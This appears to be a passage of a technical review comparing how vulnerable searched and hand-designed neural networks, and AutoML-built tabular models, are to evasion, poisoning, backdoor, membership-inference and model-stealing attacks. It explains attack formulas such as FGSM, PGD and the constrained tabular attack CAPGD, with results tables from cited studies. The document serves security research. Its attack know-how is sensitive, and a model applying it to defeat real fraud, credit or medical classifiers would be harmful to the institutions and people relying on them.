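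For membership inference, the attacker saw only the predicted label. The attack estimated how much an image had to change before the label flipped, and used that amount to guess whether the image was in the training data. Pang and colleagues scored the attack by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random training image as more likely to be a member than a random image from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

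On CIFAR-100, the average AUC was more than 0.05 higher for searched models than for hand-designed models, whose AUC stayed close to 0.5. DARTS scored 0.562 on CIFAR-10, so the attack ranked a training record above an unseen one about 56% of the time. That would tell an attacker little about a typical patient, but AUC is an average over all records and could hide a few unusual people who are much easier to identify. The hand-designed models leaked more on ImageNet32 than on the other datasets, probably because it was harder to learn and they memorised more of it.

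### A second comparison, and a reversal under a weaker attack

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, compared searched and hand-designed networks under evasion alone. They revised the paper in 2021. Their version of PGD took ten steps, with the same limit of 8/255 on each colour value. They also used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes the whole change in a single step:

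$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and the attack moves every colour value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss on that label. It computes the direction once, at the original image. PGD takes small steps and recomputes the direction after each one, so it can adjust as the image changes. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, sorted by accuracy on unaltered images.

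| Network | Origin | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Hand-designed | 93.48% | 52.43% | 24.27% |
| VGG-16 | Hand-designed | 94.07% | 52.42% | 20.03% |
| DenseNet-169 | Hand-designed | 94.74% | 53.53% | 26.21% |
| NSGA-Net | Searched | 96.94% | 66.08% | 11.10% |
| DARTS | Searched | 97.03% | 58.53% | 7.09% |
| ProxylessNAS | Searched | 97.92% | 51.73% | 3.22% |

Under FGSM, DARTS kept more accuracy than ResNet-18, and four of the five searched networks beat every hand-designed one. Under PGD, however, all five searched networks were less accurate than all five hand-designed ones. DARTS fell to 7.09%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

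The PGD result deserves more weight because accuracy under an attack shows only how well that attack worked, and a real attacker can use PGD, the stronger of the two. But FGSM takes little compute and is easy to run, and a user or automated tool that checked these networks with FGSM alone would have picked the searched ones as safer.

Differences in training are a more serious problem here than in Pang and colleagues' study. Devaguptapu and colleagues used published pretrained networks where they could and otherwise trained each network until it matched its reported accuracy, so the training recipes differed. In their CIFAR-10 results, all the hand-designed networks scored below 95% on unaltered images, and all the searched ones scored at least 96.9%. The searched networks were less accurate under PGD, but a training recipe that raises accuracy on unaltered images might produce this pattern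 with any architecture.

That can't explain all of Pang and colleagues' results. After identical training, their two groups, leaving out VGG, differed in accuracy by at most 0.7 points on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and the searched models were still easier to fool. The two studies together are stronger evidence than either alone, although training probably explains part of the gap in Devaguptapu and colleagues' table.

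The pattern is also less clear on other images. On CIFAR-100, hand-designed networks kept only 4% to 7% accuracy under PGD, and searched ones 2% to 3%. On full-size ImageNet photographs, Devaguptapu and colleagues concluded that hand-designed networks were more robust, but their own figures are mixed. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses. By this measure, the five hand-designed networks in the main comparison averaged 5.2% under PGD and the six searched ones 4.3%. But DARTS, a searched network, kept 2.94%, more than the hand-designed ResNet-18 (2.41%) and VGG-16 (1.55%).

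The best ImageNet result came from EfficientNet-B4, which kept 16.99% accuracy under PGD, compared with 10.46% for DenseNet-169, the best hand-designed network. EfficientNet starts from a small searched network and enlarges its depth and width by a fixed rule. AutoPGD, a refined form of PGD, should be at least as strong, but it left ResNet-18 with 21.65% accuracy, while plain PGD left it with 2.41%. The top-five scoring may be responsible, but this discrepancy makes small differences in the ImageNet results hard to trust.

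Devaguptapu and colleagues also reran the searches on 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. This small, specialised collection is the closest they came to a non-expert's project. DARTS kept 19.29% accuracy under PGD, ahead of every hand-designed network except VGG-16, which kept 27.59%. The other three searched networks did worse than all the hand-designed ones. On a dataset like this, a user who knew only that a network came from a search could not have told whether it was among the stronger or the weaker ones.

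### Whether the search or the search space is at fault

A search could return fragile networks because its search space contains few robust ones, or because it steers away from the many robust ones there. Randomly drawn architectures help separate these explanations, since they have the same building blocks as the searched ones but no search selected them.

Pang and colleagues found that most of the searched models gave similar results in backdoor and membership tests, but Random did not. They took this to suggest that the weakness came from the particular architectures the searches chose. Their evidence may rest on a single random draw, since they list only one accuracy figure for Random on each dataset.

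Devaguptapu and colleagues drew random architectures from the DARTS search space four times and trained them with the standard DARTS procedure. On CIFAR-10, these networks averaged 14.47% accuracy under PGD, about twice the accuracy of DARTS. The results varied by about 4.7 points either way, and a network at the low end of that range would do no better than PC-DARTS, a variant that scored 9.84%. The random networks scored 95.57% on unaltered images, so using the DARTS search instead of random selection raised ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points and lowered accuracy under attack by about 7 points.

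They then built ensembles from several small random networks and attacked each ensemble as if it were one model. The ensembles were 21.68% accurate under PGD, close to ResNet-18's accuracy, and their results varied much less between runs. Their accuracy on unaltered images was lower again, at 93.77%.

These results count against the search space as the source of the problem, because more robust networks were easy to find in it. They also fit the trade-off in the table above, where the networks with the best ordinary accuracy were the easiest to fool. A search that optimizes only for accuracy may sacrifice more robustness for it than random choice does. Pang and colleagues propose a more specific cause, that the search favors networks that train quickly.

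### How much the architecture alone can change

Jung and colleagues instead tested all 6,466 distinct architectures in NAS-Bench-201, a small search space. Each architecture had been trained separately on three datasets, giving 19,398 networks. All were trained with the same scheme and no defence against attacks. They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD with 40 steps, AutoPGD with 100 steps, and Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients.

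Some networks are more robust simply because they are larger, so Jung and colleagues compared 408 architectures with the same number of parameters. Their average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 20% to 41%, so rearranging the connections could double a network's robustness without making it any bigger. The average covers every attack at every strength, including changes of a tenth of a colour step, so a network with an average of 41% would do much worse against a strong attack.

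Most of the 20 most robust designs in this group stacked convolutions one after another. Designs with a single convolution directly connecting a cell's input to its output seemed more sensitive to attack. A skip connection between the input and output did not appear to reduce robustness as long as the cell also had stacked convolutions. Jung and colleagues present these as first observations.

The dataset also shows that searching only for accuracy can miss much more robust architectures. One simple search method tried up to 300 architectures and found networks with an average accuracy of 94.65% on unaltered images, close to the space's maximum of 94.68%. Under AutoPGD with a limit of only 1/255, their average accuracy fell to 18.74%. The most robust architecture in the space kept 54.02% under the same attack, though it may have been less accurate on unaltered images. When the method instead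 searched for accuracy under a weak FGSM attack, average accuracy rose to 23.18% under AutoPGD and fell to 93.86% on unaltered images.

NAS-Bench-201 contains no hand-designed networks for comparison, so these results can't show whether people or searches design safer ones. They do show that architecture affects robustness when training is identical. When Jung and colleagues compared results across their three datasets, networks that resisted FGSM well on one tended to do so on the others. For the attacks with many steps, the correlation was close to zero or negative. A network that resists PGD on CIFAR-10 may therefore have no advantage on a hospital's scans.

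### Why the gap matters less against a strong attacker

The networks in the main comparisons had no defences, and without them both kinds fail against a determined attacker. ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD, 24.27%, is more than three times that of DARTS, but it still misclassifies about three images in four. A clinic or an insurer facing such an attacker could not rely on either network.

In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) trained NSGA-Net, a network found by simulated evolution, ten times on CIFAR-10 without a defence. Of the images it classified correctly when not under attack, it still classified 39.73% correctly under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD with 20 steps. After adversarial training, the PGD figure was 50.75%. The researchers also evolved a new network to resist attack, using FGSM to judge the candidates. Without adversarial training, its figures were 47.88% under FGSM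 and 0.13% under PGD.

Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM for the search partly because a stronger attack would have reduced nearly every candidate's accuracy to zero, leaving no basis for selection. Comparisons between searched and hand-designed networks have the same problem, since they can show a difference only when the attack is weak enough for some networks to retain some accuracy.

Real attackers are often that weak. They may have a limited number of queries or be able to change only part of an input, so a network that takes more effort to fool could make a practical difference. Pang and colleagues' short attacks are relevant here, but they don't show how much extra effort a real attacker would need to fool a hand-designed network, because the main results count successes at a fixed number of steps.

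### Newer studies and vision transformers

A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that directly repeats Pang and colleagues' comparison, but the search was too limited to rule one out. The NERO-Net study includes no hand-designed network, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) compared evolved networks with a hand-designed one on CIFAR-10. Valentim and colleagues cite it, together with Devaguptapu and colleagues' work, as evidence that one version of NSGA-Net has some resistance to simpler attacks such as FGSM. *HERCULES* (2026), a survey of architecture search, reports a new benchmark of adversarially trained networks from NAS-Bench-201, which could help show how much the architecture still matters once networks have a defence.

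Current image models often have a different structure from the networks in these comparisons, which rely mainly on convolutions. A vision transformer, for example, divides an image into patches and calculates how each patch relates to the others. The same brief search found no test of searched vision transformers under attack.

The nearest evidence concerns accidental changes to images. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) drew 3,000 transformers at random from a widely used search space and tested them on eight collections of unusual images, including sketches and photographs with blur or bad weather. The networks' accuracy differed by an average of 1.39 points on ordinary images and 3.80 points on the unusual ones, and by as much as 11.85 points on one kind. Accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor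 of accuracy on unusual ones.

This resembles what Jung and colleagues found with convolutional networks, since in both cases a search for accuracy alone would miss some of the more reliable designs. But blur and bad weather don't adapt to the model as an attacker does, and Ho and colleagues had no hand-designed models for comparison. *AdaNCA* (2024), which proposes a way to make vision transformers more robust, cites earlier research that linked convolutional parts in these transformers to better resistance to attacks. A transformer's architecture therefore probably affects its security too, but this isn't evidence about whether automated searches choose the weaker designs.

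A non-expert's image model may also have been trained differently from the tested networks. Pang and colleagues trained each network on the benchmark itself. A cloud service or an AI agent may instead take a large network that has already learned from millions of other images and adjust it to the customer's photographs. The customer's model would inherit an architecture that someone else chose, along with most of what that network learned. Pang and colleagues' figures can't show how such a model would respond to the same attacks.

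## Why a search for fast-training models may find fragile ones

Pang and colleagues suggest that the weakness of searched models may come from a bias towards networks that learn quickly. Training every candidate to the end would take too much computation, so most search methods evaluate candidates early, which favours fast learners. Such networks tend to have a smooth loss and steady gradients, and both may help an attacker who relies on gradients. There is good evidence that searches favour fast learners, but much less that fast learning makes a network easier to attack.

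### How early grading favours fast learners

DARTS judges each change to a network's structure after a single training step, while other methods allow a few passes through the data. Suppose one candidate would reach 95% accuracy after ten passes and finish at 97.0%, while another would reach 90% and finish at 97.5%. A search that stops after ten passes picks the first one. Judging candidates early is still normal practice. *HERCULES* calls fully training candidates computationally infeasible and lists the usual shortcuts, such as sharing weights between candidates or scoring networks before any training.

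Two properties help a network learn quickly. One is a smooth loss, which means that the gradient changes slowly as the weights $\theta$ change:

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')\|\le L\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

The smaller the constant $L$, the further a training step can go before its direction becomes out of date. The other property is low gradient variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(g)=\mathbb{E}\left[\|g-\mathbb{E}[g]\|_2^2\right]$$

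Here $g$ is the gradient that training computes from a random batch of examples. If the variance is low, gradients from different batches point in nearly the same direction and training wastes little computation.

$L$ is hard to measure for a real network, so Pang and colleagues instead moved a trained network's weights in two random directions and drew contour plots of the loss. The plots for DARTS and ENAS, another searched model, were flatter than those for ResNet and DenseNet. Changing an image's pixels instead of the weights gave a similar result.

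The difference in gradient variance was much larger. Before training, the variance was more than 100 times lower in the searched models than in the hand-designed ones. It then grew as the searched models trained, but changed little in the hand-designed models. This fits the claim that searched models learn quickly at the start. It is weaker evidence about their vulnerability to attack, because attackers usually target trained models, and the gap has shrunk by then.

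### Wide, shallow cells and skip connections

The best independent evidence comes from *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019), which examined the cells produced by five popular search methods. A cell's depth is the number of links on the longest path from its input to its output. Its width is roughly the combined width of the nodes connected directly to its input. All five cells were nearly as wide and shallow as their search spaces allowed.

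Shu and colleagues then rewired these cells at random without changing their operations, and trained the results. The original DARTS cell learned faster and more steadily than its rewired versions, with a smoother loss and lower gradient variance. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the narrower versions failed to train.

A simplified calculation suggests why. In the widest possible cell, every node reads the input directly. In the narrowest, the nodes form a chain, so each one receives a signal that all the earlier nodes have already stretched or shrunk. If $\lambda^{(j)}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the $j$-th node's weights, the smoothness limit for node $i$ in the chain is larger than in the wide cell by a factor of

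$$\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{(j)}$$

If every eigenvalue is 1.5, the factor for the fourth node is $1.5^3$, or about 3.4, so the chain may have a much rougher loss. If the eigenvalues are below 1, the chain's limit would be the lower one. The calculation also leaves out the nonlinear steps inside real cells.

Faster learning did not always lead to a more accurate network. Shu and colleagues rewired five architectures found by search to make their cells as wide and shallow as possible. The final error fell for all five on CIFAR-100 but rose for four on CIFAR-10. A search that scores networks early in training may therefore miss those that would have become more accurate.

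Pang and colleagues found the same pattern in nine of their searched models, which had an average depth of 2.8. They also argue that early grading leads to too many skip connections. These connections carry gradients through a network with little distortion, which speeds up training but also gives an attacker cleaner gradients.

The evidence on skip connections is less convincing. Five of the nine models had more than one skip connection per cell, and the other four had exactly one. Pang and colleagues give no such count for hand-designed models, and DenseNet, which links all its layers with skip connections, resisted PGD attacks better than DARTS in Devaguptapu and colleagues' tests. Shu and colleagues also found that randomly swapping a cell's operations while keeping its wiring barely changed how fast it learned. A preference for models that learn fast can therefore explain the wide, shallow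 wiring better than the skip connections.

### Whether the explanation fits each attack

This explanation fits **evasion** most naturally. PGD follows the gradient, which stays accurate over a greater distance when the loss is smooth, so each step is more effective. This could well explain the high success rates in Pang and colleagues' main test, which allowed only three or seven steps.

But it explains how quickly an attacker finds a harmful change, and a slower search may still find one. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, 2022) describes defences that deliberately make the loss rough to confuse attackers. An attack that smooths the loss again can get around them. The paper also presents nine of the highest-scoring defences on a public leaderboard as examples of strong defences with smooth losses. The hand-designed networks' rougher loss may therefore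 have only slowed PGD down. Running PGD until extra steps stopped helping would show how much of the gap remained.

Gradient variance is a poor explanation for evasion. It measures how much the gradient for the weights varies between training batches. A white-box attacker computes the exact gradient for the pixels of one image, so there is no variation between batches. In the black-box attack, the noise comes from random variations of a single image, and Pang and colleagues' variance figures don't measure that noise.

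For **poisoning**, Pang and colleagues rely on a theorem about how closely a model fits its training data. If all $T$ training steps have the same size $\alpha$, it becomes

$$\text{expected gap}\le\frac{D^2+T\alpha^2\sigma^2}{T\alpha\,(2-L\alpha)}$$

The gap is the difference between the model's loss and the best loss it could reach, $D$ is the distance between the starting weights and the best ones, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on gradient variance. With 100 steps of size 0.1 and $D=1$, the limit on the gap is 0.50 when $L=10$ and $\sigma^2=4$, and about 0.13 when $L=5$ and $\sigma^2=1$. The same amount of training therefore guarantees a smaller gap for the smoother model with steadier gradients.

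But the training data include both correct and false labels, and the theorem treats them alike. A model that learns the false labels sooner also learns the correct ones sooner, and the theorem doesn't determine which effect matters more for accuracy on new images. This form of the guarantee also requires a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have. Shu and colleagues use a version for other losses, but it limits only the size of the gradient at the end of training, so the model could still be far from the best fit.

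One of Pang and colleagues' experiments also counts against this account. They built versions of DARTS with deeper cells and fewer skip connections, which should fit false labels more slowly. These versions lost more accuracy under poisoning than the original. Pang and colleagues suggest that the deeper networks also had trouble learning the correct labels. That is plausible, but it means fast fitting alone doesn't predict how much harm poisoning does.

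The paper doesn't analyse backdoors in detail. It argues that a backdoor combines evasion with poisoning, so a model that is weak against both should also be weak against backdoors. The doubts about its explanations of those two weaknesses therefore apply here too. Still, the searched models learned the trigger while losing less accuracy on clean images, as one would expect from networks that pick up new patterns easily.

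The argument for functionality stealing is more plausible. An attacker should need fewer queries to copy a model whose output changes in a simple way with its input. Smoothness in the weights does not guarantee this. Pang and colleagues plotted input contours for some of their models but did not test whether the smoother ones were easier to copy.

Their account of **membership inference** appears to have a key relationship backwards. Pang and colleagues write that a training image's distance from the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, is likely to be below some threshold. Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who developed the attack they used, state the opposite rule in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020). An image $x$ with label $y$ counts as a training member if

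$$\operatorname{dist}_h(x,y)>\tau$$

where $h$ is the model and $\tau$ is the threshold. The reason is that models tend to be more confident about images they trained on, so it takes a larger change to alter the label. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, also found that training images lay further from the boundary. *OSLO* (2024), a later paper on such attacks, likewise describes greater robustness to changes as the sign of membership.

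The mistake is probably only in the wording, because if Pang and colleagues had applied the rule backwards, the AUC for DARTS would have been 0.438, worse than guessing, instead of 0.562. But the correct rule makes the link with evasion harder to see. A model is easy to fool when images are close to its decision boundary, while membership inference relies on training images being further from the boundary than other images.

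Part of their argument still holds, because a smoother boundary could make the attack's distance estimate more accurate. The attack uses HopSkipJump, which starts from a misclassified image, finds the boundary, and moves along it towards the original. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the usual version of this method failed to find the shortest distance for more than half of the images. But Pang and colleagues did not compare how accurate the estimates were for the two groups of models, so the searched models may simply have memorised more of their training data.

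### AdvRush and the opposite prediction

*AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) assumes the opposite, that a smoother loss makes a network more robust. It modifies DARTS to penalise structures whose loss curves sharply as the input changes. It measures this curvature with the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes in every direction. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}(H)$, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

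The premise comes from a theorem that links this curvature to the worst loss an attacker can cause:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)\sim\lambda_{\max}(H)\quad\text{as } c\to 1$$

Here $c$ measures how closely the gradient lines up with the most curved direction, with 1 meaning perfect alignment. The theorem also assumes that the networks being compared have the same loss on unaltered images, and that the loss is quadratic near each image.

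The alignment assumption fits poorly for networks that have not had adversarial training. In *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) cite CIFAR-10 measurements in which $c$ was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 afterwards. They conclude that the theorem is good enough for practical use, especially with adversarially trained networks. Pang and colleagues' main comparison used networks without that training, for which the theorem offers less guidance.

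The two groups also often mean different things by smoothness. Training speed depends on how the loss changes with the weights, while AdvRush measures how it changes with the image. A network can be smooth in one sense and rough in the other. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) found that a ResNet's loss varied much more sharply with its inputs than with its weights.

Pang and colleagues try to connect the two with their own theorem that a loss smooth in the weights is also smooth in the input. The proof doesn't establish this, because it treats $L$ as a limit on the size of the gradient, when $L$ limits only how fast the gradient changes. The proof also ends with a limit on the size of the input gradient, rather than on how fast it changes. If that size limit held, it would suggest that smooth models are harder to fool with small changes to the input, since their loss would rise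 more slowly.

Their input contours are more direct evidence, but are plotted along random directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so it can change in 3,072 independent directions. If the loss had a curvature of 3,072 in one of them and none in the others, the curvature along a random direction would average just 1. The contour could look almost flat even though an attacker had one very effective direction. AdvRush instead measures curvature along the direction that FGSM uses.

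Even with the right direction, smoothness does not determine how fragile a model is. The numbers below are invented, and a change of $\delta=0.03$ is close to the usual limit of 8/255.

| Model's loss | Rise in loss after a change $\delta$ | Rise at $\delta=0.03$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steep and straight | $10\delta$ | 0.30 |
| Gentle and curved | $\delta+100\delta^2$ | 0.12 |
| Gentle and straight | $\delta$ | 0.03 |

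The two straight losses are equally smooth, yet one model is the easiest to damage and the other the hardest. Of the two gentle models, the smoother is safer, as Mok and colleagues would predict. The steep, straight model matches Pang and colleagues' concern, because an attacker can follow its gradient directly to a large rise in loss. But its main weakness is its steepness, which neither $L$ nor the Hessian measures.

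### What the correlations show

Jung and colleagues calculated steepness and curvature for every architecture in their dataset. They measured steepness with the Jacobian, which records how each output changes with each input value. Both measures correlated well with robust accuracy under FGSM and other attacks that make small changes to the input. The relationship broke down for larger changes, especially under AutoPGD. These results give AdvRush's premise some support, but only for weak attacks.

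Feng and colleagues point out that strong attacks can reduce these undefended networks' accuracy to almost zero, which leaves little variation for any measure to predict. The breakdown therefore doesn't show that steepness and curvature stop mattering.

No single measure seems to be enough, though. Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tried to predict the accuracy of the same networks from 15 quick measures, including the Jacobian and Hessian ones. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On CIFAR-10, the most important single measure scored 0.84 for ordinary accuracy but −0.31 for accuracy under PGD and 0.002 under AutoPGD, even though the attacks could change each colour value by only 1/255. All 15 measures together scored 0.65 for PGD and 0.66 for AutoPGD, so smoothness alone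 is probably far from a full explanation.

Feng and colleagues' results suggest that Pang's group and Mok's group could both be partly right. They estimated training speed with $\lambda_{\min}$, the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how the network learns. Under certain assumptions, the training error after time $t$ is at most $e^{-\lambda_{\min}t}$ times the initial error. At $t=20$, the error is therefore at most 14% of its initial level if $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.1, and at most 2% if it is 0.2. Networks with higher estimates tended to be more accurate on ordinary images and less accurate under attack. Yet they also used low curvature in the input as a sign of robustness, and their combined score predicted robustness better than the other quick measures they tested.

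A network that trains quickly could therefore be fragile even though a smooth response to its input is good for security. The evidence is still a correlation, and Feng and colleagues used a rough estimate of $\lambda_{\min}$ to save computation. The difference between searched and hand-designed networks also largely disappeared among adversarially trained models, which suggests that adversarial training can offset much of whatever makes ordinary DARTS networks easy to attack. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, DARTS kept 46.79% accuracy, between ResNet-18 at 43.22% and DenseNet-121 at 47.46%.

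### Testing whether early grading is the cause

Choosing networks for accuracy may be enough to produce fragile ones, even without early grading. Jung and colleagues ran searches for ordinary accuracy that graded each candidate on its result after 200 passes of training, and these searches still missed much more robust networks. Early grading could make the problem worse.

Pang and colleagues came closer to testing cause, because they changed the structure of DARTS and kept the training the same. In the hard case, PGD succeeded 86.7% of the time against the original, 72.7% with deeper cells, 75.0% with convolutions in place of skip connections, and 65.6% with both changes. Structure clearly affected the result, but they report no smoothness or gradient variance for these versions, so the changes may have helped for another reason.

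AdvRush provides a similar test, but with a search that favors smoothness. Mok and colleagues credit the extra smoothness to the objective for choosing the network's structure because, they say, it is the only difference between their search and the DARTS search they compared it with. Without adversarial training, the resulting network kept 55.91% accuracy under FGSM, 2.5 points more than PDARTS, another searched network. But FGSM is a weak attack, and searched networks had already looked good under it, so this result is little evidence of how the network would do under PGD.

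A better experiment would change only the grading time. Researchers could run the same search in the same space, grading candidates after one step, after five passes, or after full training, and repeat each version several times. They would then train all the chosen networks the same way and attack them until extra attack steps no longer helped. If early grading causes the fragility, longer grading should produce more robust networks, even among networks with the same size and ordinary accuracy. To test smoothness separately, they could add a penalty for roughness in the weights to some searches and in the input to others.

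For non-experts, this explanation matters most when a tool tries several neural networks on a limited budget. An AI agent that trains five image models briefly and keeps the best one is also judging them early in training, even without a formal architecture search. None of these studies tested such an agent, and its candidates might all be pretrained networks that people designed. The explanation applies even less to AutoGluon's usual work on spreadsheets, which involves no architecture search.

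## Automated models for tables of records

Banks, insurers, hospitals and security teams would mostly give AutoML tools data in tables, such as credit files, claims, patient records and network traffic logs. Tools for tables usually combine tree models or use a model pretrained on other tables. Neither approach involves an architecture search, so Pang and colleagues' results for searched image networks don't directly apply.

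### Which models the tools choose

*AutoML in Cybersecurity* gives the clearest picture of what AutoML tools pick for security data. The researchers ran eight open-source tools with default or recommended settings and limited each run to two days. They name eleven public datasets and report full results for nine tests, plus a smaller test of two tools on typing patterns.

AutoKeras builds neural networks. The other seven tools selected 62 models, of which 42 were tree models, 13 were combinations of several models, and 7 were of other kinds, such as neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a record, such as whether a claim exceeds 2,000, to reach a prediction. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random sample of the rows. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

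No tool did best on every test. PyCaret had the highest average balanced accuracy, 94.2%, but it did not finish the ransomware test. One of its scores also looks like a misprint. On fake reviews, its accuracy was 87.50% and its balanced accuracy 97.47%, while for most other tools the two figures are nearly equal. If the second figure should be 87.47%, PyCaret's average falls to 93.0%, just below the 93.5% that another tool, MLJAR, averaged on the same eight tests.

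The combined models, or ensembles, were hard to inspect, and in several cases the researchers could not tell which models they contained. To build an ensemble, a tool commonly starts with the model that makes the fewest errors on held-back rows, then repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the combined score. It can add the same model more than once, so a model it picks in five of ten rounds gets half the weight.

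Suppose an ensemble for insurance claims has three models with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they give a claim fraud scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The combined score is

$$0.5\times0.8+0.3\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=0.66$$

and the insurer investigates anything above 0.5. If the claimant finds a change that lowers only the first model's score to 0.4, the total falls to 0.46 and the claim passes. An ensemble can make evasion harder by forcing the attacker to fool several models at once. But the tool sets the weights for accuracy, and they may leave one model decisive.

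The researchers did not attack any of these models. They warn that automatically generated models are easier to copy and probe than handmade ones, but they cite Pang and colleagues' results on image models, while most of the models in their own study were tree-based.

### The missing comparison

Two limited searches found no study that attacked both an AutoML-built tabular model and a specialist-built one trained on the same data. This is a serious gap in the case against AutoML, because there is apparently no direct evidence that automated models are easier to attack than handmade ones on tabular data, the kind used in most credit, claims and intrusion decisions.

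The existing comparisons are of accuracy, and their results are mixed. In the typing test, the better of the two tools reached a balanced accuracy of 86.2%, while published handmade models have exceeded 95% accuracy. But *AutoML in Cybersecurity* also cites a phishing study in which AutoML often matched or beat experts' models.

*Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an AutoML pipeline under attack. The pipeline detects intrusions in traffic from connected devices and updates its models as new records arrive. After adversarial training, attacks reduced the accuracy of the two most robust of its five models from 99.3% to 98.5%, and that of the least robust from 98.6% to 93.3%.

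These figures probably make the models look more robust than they are. The attack changed one column at a time by a fifth of its range and kept the change only if it produced a wrong answer on its own, so it could not find an evasion that needed two changes together. Nwokoye and colleagues acknowledge that the search was limited. They also attacked records the models had been trained on and had no specialist-built model for comparison.

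### Changing a record and keeping it valid

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly and still have a valid image. Attackers have less freedom to change a record in a table, because some columns are outside their control and others depend on one another.

For example, a bank's model might use an applicant's monthly debt payments, monthly income and the ratio of payments to income. One applicant pays 900 out of 3,000, a ratio of 0.30, and the model would approve the loan at 0.27. An attack designed for images might change only the ratio, lowering it to 0.27. But the bank calculates the ratio itself, and a record with 900, 3,000 and 0.27 would be inconsistent. The applicant would have to reduce the payments to 810 or claim an income of about 3,333, and the bank may ask for payslips.

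Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, built a benchmark around such rules. Its loan dataset has 28 columns and nine rules, and its botnet dataset has 756 columns and 360 rules. One of the attacks it uses, CAPGD, adapts PGD to tables:

$$x_{t+1}=R_{\Omega}\left(\Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x_t+\eta_t\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\left[\mathcal{L}(x_t,y)-\sum_{i}p(x_t,\omega_i)\right]\right)\right)$$

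The attack raises the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ but subtracts a penalty $p$ for each rule $\omega_i$ that the record breaks. For the contradictory loan record, the penalty could be the difference between 0.27 and 0.30. As in ordinary PGD, each step has a set size $\eta_t$, and $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ limits the total change. $R_{\Omega}$ then corrects the record where it breaks rules, for instance by recalculating the ratio.

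CAPGD does not work on tree models because it needs a gradient. A tree's output stays constant until a value crosses one of its thresholds and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can still target trees with a genetic search, which creates many altered records, keeps the most promising ones and varies them again. The benchmark's main attack, CAA, applies CAPGD first and then a genetic search.

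Simonetto and colleagues evaluated more than 200 neural networks. Some with similar scores on unaltered loan records had very different scores under attack. TabTransformer's score fell from 69.5% to 7.9%, while that of STG, a network that learns which columns to use, fell only from 66.4% to 53.6%. Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's score under attack to 70.3%. But it reduced another network, TabNet, to a score of 0% even on unaltered loan records, so a tool that applied this defence automatically would have to check the result.

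The rules also affected which networks looked safest. With ordinary training, a network's resistance to attacks that ignored the rules did not predict its resistance to attacks that obeyed them.

The benchmark extends *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), which covered three datasets and three types of network. Later work has added testing tools and other kinds of model. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) presents AURORA, an open-source tool that factors the quality of the altered records into its score for a model's robustness.

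### Tree models and pretrained models under evasion

A pretrained table model such as TabPFN has learned from many artificial tables. The user supplies labelled rows, called the context, and a new record, and the model predicts the missing label without training on the user's task. This suits non-experts, and the models are accurate. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of tabular models, TabPFNv2 with tuning and ensembling outperformed AutoGluon on the smaller datasets it could handle. *TabFM-Auto* (2026) reports that newer pretrained models outperformed a four-hour run of AutoGluon 1.5. These rankings measure predictive performance, not resistance to attack.

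In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked TabPFNv2 and a similar model, TabICL, on three of the benchmark's datasets. They also attacked a random forest, XGBoost (a popular form of boosted trees) and five specialised neural networks, including STG. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and its context. The table shows the share of positive cases, such as phishing addresses, that each model still recognised before and after the CAA attack.

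| Model | Loans | Phishing addresses | Intensive-care survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

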